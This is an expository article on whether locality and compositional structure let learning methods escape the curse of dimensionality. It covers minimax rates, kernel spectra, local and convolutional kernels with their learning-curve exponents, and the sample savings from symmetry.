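# Can locality and compositional structure defeat the curse of dimensionality in learning?

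## The curse of dimensionality and what would count as defeating it

The curse of dimensionality is that the amount of data needed to recover an unknown function grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Richard Bellman introduced the phrase in 1957. The problem arises constantly in machine learning, where inputs are long lists of numbers. A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, for example, is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. No feasible number of photographs would be enough to learn an arbitrary function on that space, yet programs do learn to label photographs. A common explanation is that the functions people want to learn are built from small pieces, each of which depends on only a few variables. How much this explains depends on how the pieces fit together, on the learning method, and on what counts as escaping the curse.

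### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, a method takes $n$ examples, each an input $x$ (a list of $d$ numbers) with its label $y$, and returns a rule for predicting the labels of new inputs. The labels come from an unknown target function $f^*$, often with added noise. The test error is the rule's average loss on new inputs from the same source. Unless stated otherwise, the loss is the squared difference between prediction and truth. The training error is the average loss on the $n$ examples themselves, and a flexible enough method can reduce it to zero by memorising them.

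The sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reduce the test error to a chosen level. A learning curve plots test error against the number of training examples $n$, and on many tasks it is close to a power law, $n^{-\beta}$. Halving the error then takes $2^{1/\beta}$ times as many examples, which is 4 times as many when $\beta = 1/2$ and 1,024 times as many when $\beta = 1/10$.

### Where the exponential comes from

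If $n$ points fill a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 as evenly as possible, each point has a share $1/n$ of the volume. A small cube of that volume has sides of length $n^{-1/d}$, so neighbouring points lie about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. In one dimension, ten points give a spacing of 0.1. The same spacing takes $10^{10}$ points in ten dimensions and $10^{100}$ in a hundred, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even ten billion points in a hundred dimensions lie about 0.8 apart, so nearly every new input is far from every example.

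The spacing between examples matters because a method with no other information about the target can only predict from the labels of nearby examples. If the target is Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than its input does, then copying the nearest example's label gives an error of about the spacing. The squared error therefore falls as $n^{-2/d}$.

A cleverer rule does not help much, as Krieg and Ullrich (2026) show with a short proof in *Approximation of Functions*, a survey of how well finite samples can recover a function. Take any $n$ sample points and let $f(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest of them. Both $f$ and $-f$ are Lipschitz and equal zero at every sample point, so any method must return the same answer for the two and be wrong about at least one. The average of $f$ is at least $n^{-1/d}/8$, because cubes with sides $(1/2n)^{1/d}$ around the sample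 points fill at most half the volume, and outside them $f$ is at least half that side length. Even estimating the *average* of a Lipschitz function to within $\varepsilon$ therefore takes at least $(1/8\varepsilon)^d$ samples, which is $10^d$ for $\varepsilon = 1/80$.

In this argument, the samples have no noise and the designer of the method can put them anywhere, so the curse does not come from noisy or badly placed data. Random sampling avoids the curse when the goal is to estimate the function's average, because the typical error of a plain Monte Carlo estimate falls as $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. Recovering the whole function is harder, and Krieg and Ullrich report that randomness helps a great deal in that task for some classes of function and hardly at all for others.

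Under their formal definition, a problem suffers from the curse if, for some fixed error, the sample complexity is at least $C(1+\delta)^d$ for constants $C, \delta > 0$. The usual sign is an exponent $\beta$ that shrinks like $1/d$, because reaching error $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-1/\beta}$ examples, and $1/\beta$ grows in proportion to $d$.

### Why smoothness rescues little

Lipschitz functions can have a kink at every turn, so an obvious hope is that smoother targets are easier. Statisticians express the difficulty of a class of functions by its minimax rate, the fastest decay of worst-case error that any method can achieve over the class. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found this rate for functions with $r$ derivatives. In squared error it is

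$$n^{-2r/(2r+d)}.$$

A rough calculation explains the formula. We cut the cube into cells of side $h$ and fit a polynomial in each. If the target has $r$ derivatives, the polynomial misses it by about $h^r$, so the squared error is about $h^{2r}$. Each cell holds about $nh^d$ examples, so after averaging, noise adds a squared error of about $1/(nh^d)$. Smaller cells reduce the first error and increase the second. The two balance at $h = n^{-1/(2r+d)}$, which gives Stone's rate.

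| Derivatives $r$ | $d=1$ | $d=10$ | $d=100$ | $d=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.020 |

The entries are values of $\beta$. With two derivatives and a hundred inputs, halving the error takes about 67 million times as many examples. To keep $\beta$ at 0.67, its value for a once-differentiable function of one variable, the target needs $r = d$ derivatives, which means ten thousand for the small photograph above. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, a thesis on locality and composition in deep learning, Favero (2025) calls smoothness that grows in proportion to $d$ implausible in practice.

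Stone's rate bounds every method, so changing the learner cannot improve on it. *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) reviews work in which suitable deep networks attain this rate. They are therefore as good as any method on this class, but still fully subject to the curse of dimensionality.

However, Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021) point out in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios* that learning curves measured on images fall with exponents far above $1/d$, so real targets must have some helpful property besides smoothness.

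### Two ways to build a function from small pieces

One candidate is that the data lie near a surface of much lower dimension than $d$. Favero grants that this would help but notes that estimates of this dimension for images are still in the tens or hundreds. Two other candidates concern the target function.

The first is locality. Call a group of $t$ adjacent inputs a patch, and write $x_{(i)} = (x_i, \ldots, x_{i+t-1})$ for the patch that starts at position $i$. A local function is a sum over patches:

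$$f^*(x) = \sum_i g_i\big(x_{(i)}\big).$$

Each $g_i$ depends on $t$ variables, no matter how large $d$ is. The $g_i$ can differ between positions, or the same function $g$ can apply at every position, for example if an image feature counts equally wherever it appears.

Composition nests the pieces instead of adding them. With four inputs, a compositional function might be

$$f^*(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4) = g\big(h_1(x_1,x_2),\, h_2(x_3,x_4)\big).$$

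A function of four variables can be composed of two-input pieces without being a sum of functions of pairs. The function $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ is such a sum, so it is local with $t = 2$. The product $x_1x_2 \cdot x_3x_4$ is not, because the effect of changing $x_1$ depends on the product $x_2x_3x_4$. But it is compositional, since we can multiply within each pair and then multiply the results. When the number of inputs $d$ is a power of two, a binary tree uses $d-1$ two-input pieces in $\log_2 d$ levels.

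Either structure might help because it reduces the number of values needed to specify a function. Let every variable, including the intermediate ones, take ten values, and let $d = 16$. A table for an arbitrary function has $10^{16}$ entries. A sum of eight functions, each of a separate pair of variables, needs eight tables of 100 entries, or 800 entries in total. A binary tree of two-input functions needs fifteen such tables, or 1,500 entries. These counts don't show whether a learner can fill in the small tables from the inputs and final output alone, without observing the tree's intermediate values.

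### Three meanings of "defeat"

Suppose the test error behaves like $A(d)\, n^{-\beta}$, where the factor $A(d)$ may depend on the dimension $d$. Reaching error $\varepsilon$ then takes $n = (A(d)/\varepsilon)^{1/\beta}$ examples. Claims to have beaten the curse can refer to different parts of this expression.

The weakest claim is that the exponent $\beta$ does not depend on $d$. Additive models, in which $f^*$ is a sum of functions of one variable each, are a standard example. Horowitz and Mammen showed in 2007 that even a generalised form of these models allows the rate $n^{-2r/(2r+1)}$, which is Stone's rate with $d$ replaced by 1. But the exponent describes only the slope of the learning curve at large $n$, and $A(d)$ can still be enormous.

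*Approximation of infinitely differentiable multivariate functions is intractable* (Novak and Woźniakowski, 2009) gives an extreme example, using functions on the unit cube whose partial derivatives of every order are at most 1 in size. For any fixed $d$, the best achievable error on this class eventually falls faster than every inverse power of the number of measurements $n$. But with fewer than $2^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ measurements, the smallest error any method can guarantee at every input is exactly 1, the same as always answering zero. For $d = 100$, improving on this takes at least about $10^{15}$ measurements.

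The proof uses functions that are sums of products of the pair sums $x_1+x_2$, $x_3+x_4$ and so on, each product with its own coefficient. There are $2^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ coefficients, so with fewer measurements than that, some nonzero function of this form is zero on every measurement. A similar bound, with a smaller base, holds for mean squared error when the derivatives are also bounded on average. The result depends on exactly how one bounds the derivatives. Krieg and Ullrich cite a different class of infinitely smooth functions, studied by Vybíral, for which the curse does not occur, and they warn against concluding that smoothness never helps.

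A stronger claim is that the sample size grows only as a power of $d$. Formally, polynomial tractability requires $n \le C d^a \varepsilon^{-b}$ for all $d$ and $\varepsilon$, with $a$, $b$ and $C$ fixed. This implies an error bound with a dimension-free exponent and an $A(d)$ that grows at most polynomially in $d$. For some problems, the sample size is polynomial in $d$ at each fixed accuracy, but the power increases as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Krieg and Ullrich describe a class for which a constant times $d^{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$ random samples are enough, so the power of $d$ is about 2.3 for an error of 0.1 and 4.6 for an error of 0.01.

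The strongest claim is that the sample size does not depend on $d$ at all ($a = 0$, or strong polynomial tractability). Wasilkowski and Woźniakowski proved in 2004 that, for classes of sums of functions of $t$ variables, adjacent or not, the number of samples is polynomial in $d$ as long as $t$ grows no faster than $\log d$. They needed constant $t$ and additional assumptions to remove the dependence on $d$ completely.

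### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Even once "defeat" is defined, the claim that deep networks overcome the curse can mean any of three things: that a network of moderate size can represent the target; that $n$ examples contain enough information for some method, however slow, to recover it; or that an efficient algorithm, such as the gradient descent used in practice, finds it. Kutyniok (2020) made much the same division between expressivity, generalization and optimization when she discussed the minimax rates for nested functions that Schmidt-Hieber (2017) derived in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*.

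A theorem that Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, assemble from earlier work makes the division visible. Choose a class of networks and take the member that best fits $n$ noisy examples. Up to a constant factor, its expected squared test error is at most

$$\varepsilon^2 + \frac{\log N + 1}{n}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the distance from the target to the nearest network in the class, and $N$ is the number of networks needed to cover the class to a precision of $\varepsilon^2$. The first term concerns representation, and the second concerns how many examples it takes to pick one candidate out of $N$. A larger class reduces the first term and increases the second. For Lipschitz functions of one variable, the best compromise gives $n^{-2/3}$, which is Stone's rate for $r = d = 1$. The third question does not arise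 because Ou and Bölcskei assume that the best-fitting network has been found, a simplification they acknowledge in a footnote and describe as common in the literature.

Enough samples to determine a function may not be enough to find it quickly. Krieg and Ullrich give the example of Lipschitz functions whose Fourier coefficients have absolute values that sum to at most 1. A number of samples polynomial in $d$ is enough to recover such a function, but the algorithm that does so searches a space of at least $2^d$ dimensions, and whether a fast algorithm can match it is an open problem. Conversely, if the examples leave two very different targets possible, as they did with $f$ and $-f$ above, extra computing time does not help.

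Favero makes the same distinction for nested functions. Deep networks can represent them with exponentially fewer parameters than shallow ones, but this does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the representation.

### The learners

A kernel method makes predictions using a kernel $K(x,x')$, a fixed formula for how similar two inputs are. Its prediction at a new input $x$ is a weighted sum of the similarities between $x$ and the $n$ examples, $f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j K(x_j, x)$. Kernel ridge regression chooses the weights $a_j$ to minimise the squared error on the examples plus a penalty, the ridge, on complicated functions. This problem has a single solution with an explicit formula, so the best fit is easy to find. The method builds every prediction from a set of basic patterns, the kernel's eigenfunctions, and each pattern's eigenvalue is the weight the kernel gives it. Patterns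 with larger eigenvalues take fewer examples to learn. Roughly, $n$ examples are enough to learn the part of the target that lies along the $n$ patterns with the largest eigenvalues.

A neural network passes the input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The number of layers is the depth, and the number of units in each is the width. In a fully connected network, every unit receives every output of the previous layer. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most reduces the training error. The error is not a convex function of the weights, so gradient descent is not guaranteed in general to find the best network.

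A convolutional network restricts the connections. Each unit in the first layer receives one patch of $q$ adjacent inputs, and the same $q$ weights, called a filter, apply at every position. With one hidden layer, $H$ filters $w_h$ and a nonlinear function $\sigma$, the output is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{H}} \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_h \, \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{i \in P} \sigma\big(w_h \cdot x_{(i)}\big),$$

where $P$ is the set of patch positions and the patches now have size $q$. The patch size $q$ belongs to the learner and $t$ to the target, and the two need not match. The inner average over positions is a form of pooling, which makes the output less sensitive to shifts of the input. A locally connected network keeps the patches but has separate weights at each position, which makes it possible to study locality apart from weight sharing. With $q = d$ and a single patch, the network is fully connected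 again.

Networks can train in two quite different regimes. In the lazy regime the network is very wide and each weight barely moves from its starting value, though the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. The network then stays close to its linear approximation around the initial weights $\theta_0$,

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + (\theta - \theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),$$

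and training it amounts to running a kernel method. The kernel is the neural tangent kernel, $K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$, which in the limit of infinite width depends on the architecture and no longer on the particular random draw of weights.

In the feature-learning regime, the weights move far enough during training to change what the hidden units compute. Scaling a wide network's output by $1/H$ instead of $1/\sqrt{H}$ is one way to cause this, because small changes in the weights then no longer add up to a large change in the output. A feature-learning network can form new features in response to the examples, whereas a lazy network can only combine features that were fixed before training.

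## How a local kernel replaces the input dimension with the patch size

A network in the lazy regime is a kernel method, so any benefit of small patches must come from the kernel. For targets that are sums of patch functions, Favero and colleagues found that the learning-curve exponent depends on the learner's patch size $q$ and not on the input dimension $d$. They calculated the exponent using a general rule that predicts a kernel method's test error from the kernel's eigenvalues.

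### The error lies beyond the first $n$ eigenfunctions

Kernel ridge regression returns the function $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)^2+\lambda\|f\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the ridge and the norm $\|f\|$ measures how complicated $f$ is for this particular kernel. To define the norm, we split the kernel into its eigenfunctions $\phi_m$ and eigenvalues $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$:

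$$K(x,x')=\sum_{m}\mu_m\,\phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x').$$

Over the distribution of inputs, each $\phi_m^2$ averages 1 and the product of two different eigenfunctions averages zero. A function $f=\sum_m a_m\phi_m$ has $\|f\|^2=\sum_m a_m^2/\mu_m$, so the norm heavily penalizes eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues. This penalty matters even in the ridgeless limit $\lambda\to0$, where the method returns the function with the smallest norm among those that fit every example exactly.

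Now write the target as $f^*=\sum_m c_m\phi_m$. If $n$ examples are enough to learn the $n$ patterns with the largest eigenvalues, the test error with no noise and no ridge is roughly the part of the target that remains:

$$\varepsilon(n)\approx\sum_{m>n}c_m^2.$$

If $c_m^2$ falls as $m^{-b}$, this tail sum falls as $n^{-(b-1)}$.

This rule follows from a more detailed formula for the noise-free error,

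$$\varepsilon(n)\approx A\sum_m\Big(\frac{\kappa}{\mu_m+\kappa}\Big)^2c_m^2,\qquad n\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\Big)=\sum_m\frac{\mu_m}{\mu_m+\kappa}.$$

The equation on the right determines $\kappa$, which acts as a threshold. Each fraction in its sum is close to 1 when $\mu_m$ is far above $\kappa$ and close to 0 when it is far below, so the sum roughly counts the eigenvalues above $\kappa$. Without a ridge, this count must equal $n$, which puts $\kappa$ near the $n$-th eigenvalue. The squared factor in the error formula nearly removes the coefficients of patterns whose eigenvalues are above $\kappa$ and leaves the others almost unchanged. The factor $A$ stays bounded when the eigenvalues follow a power law, $\mu_m\sim m^{-a}$.

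For such eigenvalues, the formula reduces to the tail sum if $b<2a+1$. If the target's coefficients fall faster, so that $b>2a+1$, most of the error comes from the small errors that remain on the learned patterns, and the total falls as $n^{-2a}$ no matter how smooth the target is.

### Which versions of the rule have proofs

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan derived the formula in 2020 with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. They treated the penalised training error as the energy of a physical system, averaged over all functions at a finite temperature, and then lowered the temperature to zero, which leaves only the minimiser. The averages become tractable if the data matter only through the means and correlations of the eigenfunctions, as if the eigenfunctions took Gaussian random values. Real eigenfunctions do not behave this way, since the value of $\cos(2\pi x)$,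 for example, determines the value of $\cos(4\pi x)$ exactly.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, nevertheless found that the formula closely matched the measured test error of ridgeless regression on images of handwritten digits. The match held for three standard kernels and up to 20,000 examples.

They also proved the formula, with explicit error bounds, under two conditions. The leading eigenfunctions must not take extreme values too often, and the remaining ones must together contribute almost nothing to the similarity between different examples. Kernels that depend on the angle between points on a high-dimensional sphere satisfy both. But the bound contains the inverse sixth power of a sum, which adds the ridge to all the remaining eigenvalues. Without a ridge and with power-law eigenvalues, this sum shrinks as $n$ grows, so the guarantee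 weakens in the setting Favero and colleagues use.

*A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the ridge is at least about as large as the $n$-th eigenvalue, a wide range of kernels obey the same upper bounds as Gaussian features. With a weaker ridge and noisy labels, this equivalence fails. In the paper's experiments without a ridge, the error due to noise stayed bounded for one common kernel but grew with $n$ for the neural tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer.

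When the labels have no noise and the eigenvalues and coefficients follow power laws, Cheng and colleagues proved that the ridgeless error decays with the same exponent as the tail sum, provided the target has a finite norm and is not too smooth. For rougher targets they proved only an upper bound, which may not be tight. A random target as rough as the learner's own kernel always has an infinite norm, so only the upper bound applies to it.

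The rule can also be wrong. *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2022) gives an example with a single input variable $x$, where the label is the sign of $x$ and the density of the data vanishes in proportion to $|x|$ near zero. The rule predicts that the error falls as $n^{-4/3}$, but the true ridgeless error falls as $n^{-1}$. Nearly all of this error comes from the gap between the two training examples closest to zero on either side, which contains about $1/n$ of the data. The label jumps from $-1$ to $1$ at zero, but the prediction changes gradually across the gap. The error therefore depends on the positions of two random points and varies from one training set to the next, whereas the replica method assumes that such variation averages out. The rule holds again if the ridge is large enough, or if the density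 does not vanish at zero, in which case the predicted and true errors both fall as $n^{-1}$.

Favero and colleagues use uniformly distributed data, which avoids this failure. Two results support the rule in their setting. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart proved it in 2020 for examples on a regular lattice, when the target is a random function and both its correlations and the learner's kernel depend only on distance. The tail sum is also a proven lower bound on the error when the learner's kernel equals the target's correlation function. For rough targets and randomly placed examples, the ridgeless rule remains a well-tested heuristic.

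### A kernel made of patch kernels

Favero and colleagues used a teacher-student setup, in which one kernel generates the targets and another learns them. Each target is a local function with patches of $t$ variables. Its pieces are Gaussian random fields, random functions whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. The correlation between a piece's values at patches $z$ and $z'$ depends on $z-z'$, and the correlation's leading non-smooth term near $z=z'$ is proportional to $\|z-z'\|^{\alpha}$.

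The exponent $\alpha$ measures smoothness. If $\alpha>2r$, a typical piece has at least $r$ derivatives, so $\alpha$ corresponds roughly to $2r$. The Laplacian kernel $e^{-\|z-z'\|}$ has $\alpha=1$ and generates continuous but jagged functions, like the path of a particle in Brownian motion. An infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and random weights has $\alpha=3$.

The learner's kernel is an average of kernels on patches of $q$ variables:

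$$K(x,x')=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}C\big(x_{(i)},x'_{(i)}\big).$$

A locally connected network with one hidden layer has a neural tangent kernel of this form, where $C$ is the kernel of a fully connected network on $q$ inputs. Each hidden unit takes a single patch as input, so the product of gradients that defines the kernel splits into one term per patch. The kernel of a convolutional network instead compares every patch of $x$ with every patch of $x'$.

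The spectrum is easiest to find when the patches do not overlap, which gives $d/q$ patches. Let the inputs be uniform on the unit cube with opposite faces joined, and let $C$ depend only on $z-z'$. The eigenfunctions of $C$ are then waves, $\cos(k\cdot z)$ and $\sin(k\cdot z)$, where $k$ is a list of $q$ frequencies. Their eigenvalues fall as $|k|^{-(q+\alpha')}$, where $\alpha'$ is the smoothness exponent of the learner's kernel, defined like $\alpha$.

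The eigenfunctions of the whole kernel $K$ are the same waves, each applied to a single patch. We can check this by multiplying $K(x,x')$ by a wave on patch $i$ of $x'$ and averaging over $x'$. The term of $K$ for patch $i$ returns the wave times its eigenvalue. The wave averages to zero in every other term, because those terms do not involve patch $i$. The eigenvalues of $K$ are therefore those of $C$ multiplied by $q/d$.

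A kernel on the full input also has waves that run across all $d$ variables, and the number of waves with frequency up to $R$ grows as $R^d$. The local kernel has only about $(d/q)R^q$ such waves. If $n$ examples are enough to learn $n$ waves, the full kernel can learn frequencies up to about $n^{1/d}$, and the local kernel up to about $(nq/d)^{1/q}$. For $d=9$ and $n=3{,}000$, ignoring constants, the limit is about 2.4 for the full kernel and 10 for a local kernel with $q=3$.

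### The tail sum

Suppose first that the patches of the learner and the target have the same size, $q=t$. The target's squared coefficients fall as $|k|^{-(\alpha+q)}$, and the number of waves with frequency near $R$ is proportional to $R^{q-1}$. The part of the target beyond the first $n$ waves is then

$$\int_{n^{1/q}}^{\infty}R^{q-1}\,R^{-(\alpha+q)}\,dR=\int_{n^{1/q}}^{\infty}R^{-\alpha-1}\,dR\;\sim\;n^{-\alpha/q}.$$

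The exponent is therefore $\beta=\alpha/q$, so the local kernel replaces the input dimension $d$ with the patch dimension $q$. When $\alpha=2r$, the error scales as $n^{-2r/q}$, the squared error one would expect for a function with $r$ derivatives from noise-free examples spaced $n^{-1/q}$ apart. For a Lipschitz function ($r=1$) and a patch that covers the whole input ($q=d$), this is the $n^{-2/d}$ rate of nearest-neighbour prediction.

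Now let the learner's patches be larger than the target's, $q>t$. Each piece of the target varies in only $t$ of the $q$ directions within a patch, so most of the learner's waves have a coefficient of zero. The exceptions have at most $t$ adjacent nonzero frequencies. Their number near frequency $R$ is proportional to $R^{t-1}$, and their squared coefficients fall as $R^{-(\alpha+t)}$. The tail sum becomes

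$$\int_{n^{1/q}}^{\infty}R^{t-1}\,R^{-(\alpha+t)}\,dR\;\sim\;n^{-\alpha/q}.$$

The target's patch size $t$ cancels inside the integral, as $q$ did before, but the learner's patch size remains because it sets the lower limit. The kernel orders waves by frequency alone, so all the waves in $q$ dimensions count towards the first $n$, including those absent from the target. A fixed kernel cannot adapt this order to the labels.

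A two-variable example shows the effect of using larger patches than the target requires. Let the target be a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$, so that $t=1$. With $q=2$, the learner's waves correspond to pairs of whole numbers in the plane. The first 10,000 pairs fill a disc of radius 56, but only the roughly 225 on the two axes matter for the target. With $q=1$, all 10,000 waves lie on the axes and reach a frequency of 2,500. Since the remaining error falls as $R^{-\alpha}$, where $R$ is the highest frequency reached, the smaller patches reduce it about 44-fold when $\alpha=1$.

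### Conditions, and the floor for small patches

Favero and colleagues rigorously prove a theorem about the tail sum, then rely on the rule above to turn it into a statement about test error. They average the error over random targets, so the result describes typical targets, not the worst case. They also assume uniform inputs and noiseless labels.

The target also must not be too smooth for the learner's kernel, which here means $\alpha\le2(\alpha'+q)$. This restriction is mild, since a Laplacian learner with $q=3$ satisfies it for every $\alpha$ up to 8.

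If patches overlap, a wave that spans $u$ adjacent variables fits inside $q-u+1$ patches, and its eigenvalue is larger by that factor. This slightly favours narrow waves but does not change the exponent. Using a convolutional learner for a shift-invariant target does not change it either, because weight sharing reduces the number of examples needed by only a constant factor.

Most importantly, every patch of the target must fit inside a patch of the learner. With overlapping patches this requires $q\ge t$, and without overlap $q$ must be a multiple of $t$. If the learner's patches are too small, its eigenfunctions cannot express the target, and the error levels off at a positive value however many examples there are. This value is the squared norm of the part of the target that no sum of functions of $q$-variable patches can match. For instance, suppose the inputs are independent and equal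 to $\pm1$ with equal probability, and the target is $x_1x_2x_3$. This product is uncorrelated with every function of two of the inputs, so a learner with $q=2$ can do no better than predict zero everywhere.

Choosing too small a patch is thus riskier than choosing one that is too large. For $t=3$ and $\alpha=1$, halving the error takes 8 times as many examples with $q=3$ and 32 times as many with $q=5$. With $q=2$, the error eventually stops falling.

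### Simulations

Favero and colleagues tested the prediction with ridgeless regression. They used overlapping patches and Laplacian pieces for both target and learner, so $\alpha=\alpha'=1$ and the predicted exponent is $1/q$. They drew inputs uniformly from a cube, with $d=9$ except when varying the dimension. Training sets ranged from 128 to 8,192 examples, and each curve averaged 128 runs, each with a new random target.

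The measured curves followed $n^{-1/q}$ regardless of $d$. When the learner's patches covered the whole input, $q=d$, the exponent fell to $1/d$ and the curse of dimensionality returned. The error stopped falling with more data if the learner's patches were smaller than the target's. For a convolutional target, local and convolutional learners with the same patch size had parallel curves.

These experiments depart slightly from the theory because the cube's opposite faces are not joined. Other runs departed further. On a sphere, the exponent was again $1/q$ for small patches, and it was $1/(d-1)$ for $q=d$, as expected for a surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. Favero and colleagues also found the same exponents when they replaced the Laplacian pieces with the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network, whose eigenfunctions are not waves, and when they used kernels computed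 from random networks about a million units wide.

The agreement suggests that the exact assumptions about the data and the kernel mostly serve to simplify the calculation. However, the tests only cover 128 to 8,192 examples, a range over which an error that falls as $n^{-1/3}$ shrinks by a factor of 4, and one that falls as $n^{-1/9}$ by only 1.6. All the pieces had $\alpha=1$, so the experiments test how the exponent depends on patch size but not on smoothness. The inputs also had only nine variables, far fewer than a photograph has. In the same paper, learning curves for local kernels on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, also fall faster with smaller patches.

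### Results with a ridge

To put the result on firmer ground, Favero and colleagues also analysed a ridge that shrinks as the training set grows, $\lambda\sim n^{-\gamma}$ with $0<\gamma<1/2$. Such a ridge is far larger than the $n$-th eigenvalue, so the ridge itself decides which waves the method learns. The method captures those with eigenvalues above $\lambda$, which means frequencies up to about $n^{\gamma/(q+\alpha')}$. The rest of the target gives

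$$\beta=\frac{\gamma\,\alpha}{q+\alpha'}.$$

This exponent also does not depend on $d$ or $t$, but it is much smaller than the exponent without a ridge. For $\alpha=\alpha'=1$ and $q=3$, it stays below $1/8$, compared with $1/3$.

The derivation uses a theorem that Jacot and colleagues proved in 2020 for eigenfunctions with Gaussian values. Favero and colleagues assume that it also holds for waves, whose values are not Gaussian. This assumption is known as Gaussian universality. They call it natural because the values of a wave are bounded, but they do not prove it.

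Later bounds by Cheng and colleagues suggest that the calculation doesn't need this assumption. They apply to kernels with bounded eigenfunctions, such as waves, and to ridges as small as the $n$-th eigenvalue. For the local kernel's spectrum with $q=t$, they show that the error falls at least as fast as the formula above predicts, provided that the target is smoother than the learner's kernel ($\alpha>\alpha'$). The smallest ridge they cover corresponds to $\gamma=1+\alpha'/q$, where the exponent equals the ridgeless $\alpha/q$.

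Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, described the derivation of Favero and colleagues as heuristic and proved a similar result in a different setting. Their inputs are lists of $d$ values of $\pm1$, all equally likely, and the labels may be noisy. With a suitably tuned ridge, the local kernel's expected error on a local target is at most

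$$C\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)^{\theta},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $d$, and the exponent $\theta$ depends only on the kernel for a single patch and the smoothness of the pieces. For Lipschitz pieces $\theta$ is of order $1/q$, whereas for a fully connected kernel and a Lipschitz target the exponent is of order $1/d$.

Unlike an exponent alone, this bound also controls the factor in front of the power law. If $q$ and the total size of the pieces are fixed, the number of examples needed for a given error grows only in proportion to $d$. This meets the definition of polynomial tractability with $a=1$.

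Misiakiewicz and Mei also calculated how many examples are needed to learn a local polynomial of degree $\ell$ when $d$ and $q$ are both large. The local kernel needs about $dq^{\ell-1}$ and the fully connected kernel about $d^{\ell}$. For $d=100$, $q=10$ and $\ell=3$, that is about 10,000 examples for the local kernel and 1,000,000 for the fully connected one. They tested the prediction on a sum of products of three adjacent inputs, with $d=30$ and $q=10$. The predicted numbers were 3,000 and 27,000, respectively, and the simulations agreed well with the theory.

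### No interactions between distant patches

These results apply only to targets that are sums of patch functions. Favero and colleagues compare such a target to a "bag of words", in which a class depends on which features are present and not on how they are arranged. Each patch adds to the output, and its contribution does not depend on what the other patches contain.

In this theory, the patch size needed to represent an interaction depends on the distance it spans, not on how many variables it involves. The product $x_1x_{50}$, for example, involves only two variables, but a one-layer local kernel can represent it only if a single patch covers both, so patches of three variables are too small. In an input of a hundred variables or more, this requires $q\ge50$, and the exponent is then at most $\alpha/50$.

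Stacking layers is another way to connect distant patches. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (Bietti, 2021) showed that a kernel with one convolutional layer contains only sums of functions of individual patches, whatever pooling follows it. A second layer with a quadratic kernel adds functions of pairs of patches.

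## What weight sharing and pooling add to locality

Besides being local, a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position and pools the results, which suits a target whose value stays the same when the input shifts. Yet when Favero and colleagues gave local and convolutional kernels the same shift-invariant target, their learning curves were parallel, so assuming shift invariance did not change the exponent. For most symmetries, knowing the symmetry likewise leaves the exponent unchanged but divides the number of examples needed by roughly the number of symmetric copies of each input.

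### Why a symmetry divides the number of examples

Let $G$ be a group of $|G|$ transformations of the input. The standard example is the $d$ cyclic shifts of a list of $d$ numbers, in which numbers pushed off one end re-enter at the other. A target is invariant if $f^*(gx)=f^*(x)$ for every $g$ in $G$. Averaging a kernel over the group gives a learner that is invariant too:

$$K_G(x,x')=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}K(gx,x').$$

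For kernels that depend only on the angle between points on a sphere, and for groups that permute the coordinates, the averaged kernel has the same eigenvalues as the original but keeps only the invariant eigenfunctions. On the circle, for example, the eigenfunctions are $1$, $\sin k\theta$ and $\cos k\theta$. If the target is unchanged by the reflection $\theta\to\pi-\theta$, only the sines with odd $k$ and the cosines with even $k$ remain, which is half of them. The $n$-th remaining eigenfunction was roughly number $2n$ on the original list, so $n$ examples with the averaged kernel are as useful as $2n$ with the original.

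Bietti, Venturi and Bruna proved the general version for permutation groups in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021). The invariant fraction of the polynomials of degree $k$ on the sphere is an average over $G$ of a quantity that equals 1 for the identity and tends to zero for every other transformation as $k$ grows. The fraction therefore tends to $1/|G|$, and the error eventually behaves as if there were $n|G|$ examples instead of $n$.

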